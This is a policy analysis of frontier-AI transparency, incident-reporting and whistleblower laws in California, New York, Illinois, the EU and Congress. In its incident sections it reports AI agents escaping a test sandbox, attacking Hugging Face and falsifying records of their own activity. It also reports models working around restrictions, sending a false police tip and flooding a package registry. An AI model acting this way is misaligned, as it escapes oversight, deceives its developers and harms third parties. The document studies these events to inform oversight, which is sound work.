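How people respond also depends on how much they think a halt would lose, and Amodei thinks it would lose a great deal. If the loss from halting safe AI were 80 instead of 20, the moderate would halt only if he put the danger above 44.4%. A warning raises his estimate only to 43.75%, so he would continue. He would be more willing to accept restrictions that were more selective and caused smaller losses. Fist and colleagues want better verification technology partly because it could let governments limit the most dangerous activities while permitting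 beneficial ones.

A single figure for p also makes people look more certain than they are. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than from randomness, as in a dice roll. It describes a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone equally ignorant about AI could have a range for p that includes the 17% threshold, so the model would give no clear answer.

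Finally, the model treats p as fixed, although the measures may change it. Studying incidents might make AI safer, while news of a rival's breakthrough might make companies race harder. The moderate's gain from the signal would disappear if the measures that provided it also raised his p from 10% to about 29%, so modest side effects would not cancel the benefit of disclosure.

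## Requiring developers to disclose capabilities, risks and safety plans

A warning sign can change a decision only if the people deciding hear about it, and most evidence about frontier models starts out inside the companies that build them. Disclosure laws force some of it out. A law could make a developer reveal four quite different things:

- Its safety framework: the document in which it explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it will do if it finds one.
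- Test results for each model: what the company checked, what it found and whether outsiders took part.
- Intended behaviour: the goals and principles that the company trains a model to follow.
- Research automation: how much of the company's own AI research its AI systems do, and how much they speed it up.

Legislators have concentrated on requiring developers to disclose safety frameworks and test results. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo called for developers to disclose how they intend their models to behave, but California's law, which other states then copied, does not require this. The automation of AI research matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement, but the public knows about it mainly from what company leaders choose to say.

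### What one company asked for

In July 2025, before any American state had enacted such a law, Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The proposal would require companies to write a safety framework, post it on a public website and certify that they follow it. With each new model, they would also publish a system card summarising how they tested the model, what they found and what precautions they took. Lying about compliance would be illegal. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for serious breaches, though companies would have 30 days to correct them.

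Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also noted that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and argued that disclosure would help policymakers find out whether they needed to do more. Anthropic and its main rivals already had similar frameworks, so the law would have required them to change little. Its main effect would have been to stop them from withdrawing their disclosures later, as their models became more powerful.

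The proposal left out the compulsory audits and embedded outside evaluators that Amodei now wants. It also did not cover intended behaviour or models that a company uses only in-house. Companies could black out trade secrets and confidential business information.

### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Most of the duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

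When any covered developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping human control.

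SB 53 makes each company's own safety promises binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking them, but it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A company can also rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days after an important change to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore raise an inconvenient risk threshold before explaining why. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the law as starting with transparency and building up the evidence for later regulation. Pessimists and moderates can both support that as a first step, but pessimists will doubt that there is time for the later regulation.

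New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Unlike California's law, the act lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules and enforce them, which may matter more in the long run.

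Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because few companies are likely to build a separate model for each state.

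### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect them against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that signs gives its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office and sends a report on each model when it puts the model on the market. The report covers test results, the principles the company wants the model to follow, and how the company uses the model, including any use in developing other models.

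The Code therefore touches on all four kinds of information, but most of it stays with the regulator. Companies publish summaries only where that would help people assess or reduce the risks. In California, they have to put their reports on their websites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also points out this difference. Companies will put less in a public report than in one for the AI Office, but a public report has many more readers who may spot a mistake. If the AI Office's staff miss something, hardly anyone else is in a position to notice.

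### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's 10²⁶ threshold and adds two higher tiers, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model, including its risk assessments and their results.
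- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit and register with the government.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also hire a licensed verification organisation. It assesses at least every six months whether their framework and precautions are good enough.

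The assessments for very large developers go beyond anything in the state laws because someone other than the company decides whether its safety plan is adequate. The bill calls precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An assessor would therefore have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which pessimists and moderates disagree about. Amodei could expect a well-run company to pass, while someone at MIRI would fail any model that looked like a serious step towards superintelligence.

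The bill would let an official raise the FLOP and spending thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem as training methods improve, because developers may be able to build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 instead requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The heavier duties in both SB 53 and the bill also depend on revenue, so a company that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would avoid them. Anthropic had suggested a cut-off of roughly $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and a test based on spending alone would cover such a company.

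| Law | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California's law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
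| EU AI Act | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | $1 million per violation per day for breaking the disclosure and audit rules; $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Not passed |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. A year-long breach of the federal bill's disclosure rules could cost a company $365 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU €300 million.

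### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them with a federal rule or simply forbidding them. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation. By November, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill to pre-empt state AI laws, as Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. President Trump backed them and demanded "one Federal Standard", as quoted by Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

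In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's threat to withhold federal broadband money made Virginia's lawmakers hold back, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the laws it objected to, and only Congress can stop the states altogether.

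In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety provisions the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it pre-empted so much state law.

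The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, though the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response to the bill *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

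Someone who wants more disclosure could reasonably support or oppose this trade. The federal duties would be stronger than California's in several respects and would apply nationwide, but states would lose the power to tighten the rules in response to new evidence. That power matters more to a pessimist, who expects today's rules to prove far too weak, than to a moderate who mainly wants a single workable standard.

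The bill has got no further than committee since it was introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on AI legislation and a president who still opposed regulation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the next Congress want to regulate AI, but their bills would have to survive Trump's veto. Londono hopes this will lead to light federal regulation, and the state laws remain in force until then.

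### How much disclosure is enough

Pessimists and moderates can both support all these laws, but they expect different things from the disclosures. Moderates see a thorough, reassuring safety report as a reason to let a company release its model. Pessimists learn something from a bad report but very little from a reassuring one, because they expect, as MIRI does, that many of the worst failures won't show up in tests of weaker systems. They have more use for facts about how fast the AI race is moving, especially about the automation of AI research.

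People planning for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development have described four regimes that would go well beyond current law. They also guessed how much of each regime's algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building AI, would leak to outsiders such as secret projects:

| Regime | Who can follow frontier research | Share of algorithmic advances that would leak |
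|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors; the public may get edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors, who have to stay on site | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No new advances to leak |

The planners call these figures very rough and admit that they are not security experts.

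Under total research transparency, nearly all code, experiments and research documents would become public. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would stay secret inside data centres. Some of these centres would be used for research and others for running finished models. Anyone could buy computing time in the research centres and study a model partway through its training. To make weights hard to smuggle out, operators would limit the research centres' output to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public archive. At that speed, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer.

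Filtered transparency would keep the research inside a security boundary, but the estimated leak is still large because researchers could go home and would remember what they had learned. Algorithmic security would stop most of the leak by forbidding researchers to leave or communicate with anyone outside, but everyone else would then have to trust the people inside.

The planners prefer total transparency, mostly because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate for technical advice when research is secret. Publishing it would let any expert point out flaws in a company's safety case, and let many more people do alignment research on the latest models. Companies would also have less reason to race. A developer may now be tempted to work on designs whose reasoning people can't read, for fear that a rival will get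 there first, but it would gain little if everyone could copy the result at once. Public training records would also make it much harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model.

They also see drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and the leading companies and much of the US government would probably resist. The leaks would also help secret projects. They respond that the agreement would limit how many new algorithms anyone developed, so there would be fewer to steal.

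That answer depends on having the agreement in place. If the US published its companies' algorithms today, it would help every rival catch up, including the careless ones. A pessimist can also object that nobody can take back a published algorithm. If it lets people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, a later halt becomes harder to enforce. The shutdown regime, which resembles what MIRI wants, avoids the problem because inspectors would have to check what data centres were doing but would not need to read anyone's algorithms. So the people most worried about AI may need less research transparency for their preferred policy than people who want development to continue.

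Current laws raise this problem much less, because they require companies to describe risks and precautions rather than methods. They also let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under SB 53, a company must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but it does not have to send that version to the state. The FRONTIER Act would give the government an unredacted copy. For very large developers' assessments, officials could also challenge redactions they thought excessive. This seems the better way to protect trade secrets, because companies could keep information from their rivals but not from the regulator.

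### Checking the paperwork, and looking inside the company

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to publish a safety framework and then ignore it, but only California's attorney general can sue, and only after learning of the violation. From 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will help reveal whether companies follow their frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. It would bar them from having a financial stake in the company or charging a fee that depends on their findings.

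Even a perfect compliance audit shows only that a company kept its promises, not that those promises were adequate. The federal bill's licensed verifiers would address this problem, but only at the very largest companies, which would choose and pay their own verifiers. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which weakens its reason to be careful.

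A model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. A company might use its best model for months to build the next one, and a model could escape or be stolen at any point. SB 53 requires public reports only when a company makes a model available to others. For models in internal use, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The FRONTIER Act would do the most to address these risks, because its verifiers would have to examine internal use as well as released models.

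None of the American measures requires companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Fist and colleagues would also leave this reporting voluntary, even though their recommendations are about automated AI R&D. Quarterly summaries may arrive too late if automation speeds up research as much as some people expect. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes Ball and Kokotajlo's rule that companies announce major new capabilities as soon as they see them.

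## Requiring developers to report incidents

An incident report describes what happened when something went wrong, including problems the company never thought to test for, while a safety report sets out what the company expects of a model. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to file incident reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own rules.

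A law that requires developers to report incidents has to define which events count, including how much harm or danger makes them reportable. It also has to set a deadline and specify who receives the report, what the recipient does with it and who else may see it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot get it through a records request.

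### Why near misses matter

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such events to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

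Near misses matter even more when investigators have no catastrophes to study. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each independently fails one time in ten. A thousand dangerous situations would then produce, on average, one disaster and 27 cases in which two safeguards failed and the third held. A regulator who saw those 27 reports could get the weak safeguards fixed. This calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, but a pessimist would expect a sufficiently capable model to get past all three at once, with few near misses beforehand.

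### What the laws and bills cover

| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of model weights or "loss of control" that kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm; deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Covered |
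| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Covered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the Code, also "a serious cybersecurity breach" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act | As in California, but weight theft and "loss of control" count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | Covered |
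| AI Incident Reporting Act | A model's attempts to "evade human oversight", "circumvent safeguards" or "resist shutdown"; weight theft; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | Covered |

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act also require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72-hour deadline is one of the few important ways New York's law differs from California's. New York's reports contain the same four items, according to IRMI.

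The widest definition of an incident is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has been in committee since 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). A developer would have to report some capabilities as soon as it found them, including the ability to help substantially with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The bill also covers models that can speed up or automate AI research, but only if they show this ability "when unprompted". Companies usually tell their models to do research, so they could argue that the clause hardly ever applies.

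The same bill has a near-miss clause, which covers serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented. The clause would not apply if the developer's last safeguard worked after all the others had failed, though aviation investigators would want to hear about that case too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safety filters and confined the models to an isolated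 environment. By OpenAI's account, the models escaped, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices, mostly between 7 and 13 July, studying what the agents had done (METR, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts said the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring it.

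An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity. Redwood Research attributes about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, during the incident. Some agents also falsified records of their own activity, which matters for the legal question.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Fist and colleagues judged that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it defines a reportable incident in the same words as SB 53. Most of that definition clearly does not cover the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Only the deception clause could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic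 risk.

The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law covers only tests meant to bring out the deception itself, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion by reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena considered every part of the clause uncertain and concluded that the law "arguably" did not apply. Writing in July, they noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified records make deception much easier to establish, but increased catastrophic risk remains the hardest part to prove. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just done so. OpenAI could reply that they came nowhere near killing 50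 people or causing a billion dollars in damage. Fist and colleagues therefore overstate the point, since the text could be read as requiring a report. But the company is the first to judge whether the duty applies, and this wording makes it easy to decide that it doesn't.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have made the incident reportable. The U.S. House text requires developers to report "loss of control" even if no one is injured. It doesn't define the phrase, but it would presumably cover models that escaped a test and attacked another company. However, both SB 53 and the federal bill have a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the unreleased model passed it.

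The AI Incident Reporting Act would avoid this problem because the Commerce Department would choose which models the Act covers based on their capabilities or other signs of danger. The Act exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately elicits in a test, as long as the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test naturally elicits hacking, but it had not designed the test to elicit an escape, so it would probably have had to file a report.

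OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether even EU law required this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. The Act may also not cover a model that a company never puts on the European market. The institute thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for the duty to report, and that a proper report would then have had to include the unreleased model as well. On that reading, the duty depended on Sol, which was behind about 5% of the activity.

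### Legal consequences of the break-in

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. An executive order has since directed California officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like it. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report four kinds of event even if no one is harmed: a breach involving unreleased weights, a model bypassing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. A company can tell whether one of these has happened without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

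OpenAI also wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that the company might partly want to hinder competitors. That is a reason to examine any wording OpenAI proposes, but a duty to report autonomous cyberattacks puts little burden on a company whose models don't carry them out.

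California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. American prosecutors might also be able to use the federal computer hacking law. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument plausible, but courts would have to decide what intent means when a company's software breaks into a system without instructions.

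### Deadlines and detection

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. If the reporting period had started then, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, a seven-day deadline on 26 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made much difference.

Most of the delay came before that. Agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July, and OpenAI has said agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

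Anthropic had a similar problem. In October 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

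A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the part of those two months after Anthropic noticed the tip. SB 53 and both federal bills start the clock when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly has fewer incidents to report. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The false tip might not have been reportable, since it injured nobody and may not have involved a model evading anyone's control. The incident clauses of SB 53 and the federal bills direct reports to government agencies and don't require a developer to warn the organisation its model has affected.

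### What each side hopes to gain

Moderates want incident reports because they show which safeguards fail. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI overhauled its response system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. If other companies learned the same details, they could check their own test environments without suffering a break-in first.

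Pessimists hope incidents will move the public and governments towards a halt. Arnold and Llerena similarly expect real incidents to help resolve political disagreements as well as factual ones. But an incident that a company handles well may reassure moderates instead, just as a clean safety report would.

The two groups may therefore want different rules on secrecy. Moderates can be content with reports that reach only regulators and other developers, while pessimists who hope to change public opinion need some reports to become public. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, congressional leaders and committee chairs would hear about an ordinary incident within 30 days and about one with an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm within 48 hours. Everyone else would depend on a leak or a voluntary announcement. Publishing anonymised findings soon after each incident, as the Institute for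 Law & AI suggests, would give pessimists some of what they want without helping attackers.

### Whether companies will report, and whether anyone will use the reports

Companies already leave some incidents unreported. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the unclear European definition may be partly to blame. In California, SB 53's fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. The law also lets members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so the victim of an attack could alert the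 state even if the developer did not.

Fear of liability gives companies another reason not to report incidents. The Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but reporting does not protect a company from sanctions. Moran's bill offers much more protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. People could still sue over the incident if they obtained their evidence independently, and the government could still act to prevent harm.

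Protection from punishment makes sense if the aim is to learn about faults. The ban on using reports to regulate seems a mistake, because a government that learned of a dangerous practice might be unable to make the company stop until the danger was pressing. The ban would be worst for pessimists, but it would also prevent the gradual tightening of rules that moderates favour.

Reports may also achieve little after they arrive. California's office must read what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. It also can't pass a report to other developers exposed to the same fault, and the same failure to share a report preceded the TWA crash. METR's findings show how much more an investigation can uncover than a short statement. But METR investigated by agreement with OpenAI, which limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and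 collaboration in the attack and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony and bring in outside experts.

If serious incidents are rare, regulators may have too few to find patterns. This is a strong objection to SB 53 as written, because a law that requires reports only after deaths will collect little information until it is too late. The objection is weaker against a law that includes near misses. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes from test environments within days of OpenAI announcing its own, so such escapes are evidently not unique to one company.

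The number of incident reports California has received is not yet public. SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and requires yearly summaries, with anonymised and combined figures, starting in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Office has received at least one report, from OpenAI, about the Hugging Face break-in.

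## Protecting employees who report dangers

OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki but did not disclose this until independent researchers did (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Some OpenAI employees presumably knew as well. Whistleblower laws make it safer for such employees to speak up by forbidding employers from punishing them for it.

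### What ordinary whistleblower law leaves out

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. California's general law covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the law and tells a government agency or someone with authority over her. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this law does not cover contractors, or employees who report dangers that don't violate any law. New York's general law covers both.

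Much of what alarms people about AI is legal. No American law sets how safe a frontier model has to be, so an engineer who thinks a training run could end in disaster may have no offence to report. SB 53 narrowed this gap a little by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, but it is still legal to create a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

How much a whistleblower law helps depends on six things:

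- Who it covers: only employees, or also contractors, former staff and outside testers.
- What they may report: only lawbreaking, or also serious danger.
- Whom they may tell: a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the public.
- How sure they must be: a "reasonable belief" standard protects someone who turns out to be wrong, as long as the facts she had gave her good grounds.
- What they get if the employer retaliates: their job back, lost pay or damages.
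- Whether a contract can take the protection away.

### The "right to warn"

In AI, the campaign for better protection began with a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity, which made up much of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024 and gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. After the terms became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel equity they had already earned, whatever they had signed.

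In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks.

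The signers asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* also reported. Companies would stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, and they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

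Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details of what was wrong. People bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily provide details, but without that information readers had little way to judge whether the alarm was justified.

### Three sets of rules compared

| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules for the AI Act |
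|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Current and former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific danger that the company has not dealt with appropriately | Breaches of the AI Act |
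| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Remedy | Court orders, attorney's fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Varies by country; the employer has to justify the dismissal |
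| Can a contract waive it? | No | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | In force since August 2026 |

SB 53 protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law, but only for a small group. Lawmakers removed contractors before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The clause also excludes engineers who train models but have no safety duties. They could report a breach of SB 53 under California's general law, but their employer could fire them for reporting a danger that was legal. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the rest of SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for these weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *California's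 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the limits may discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

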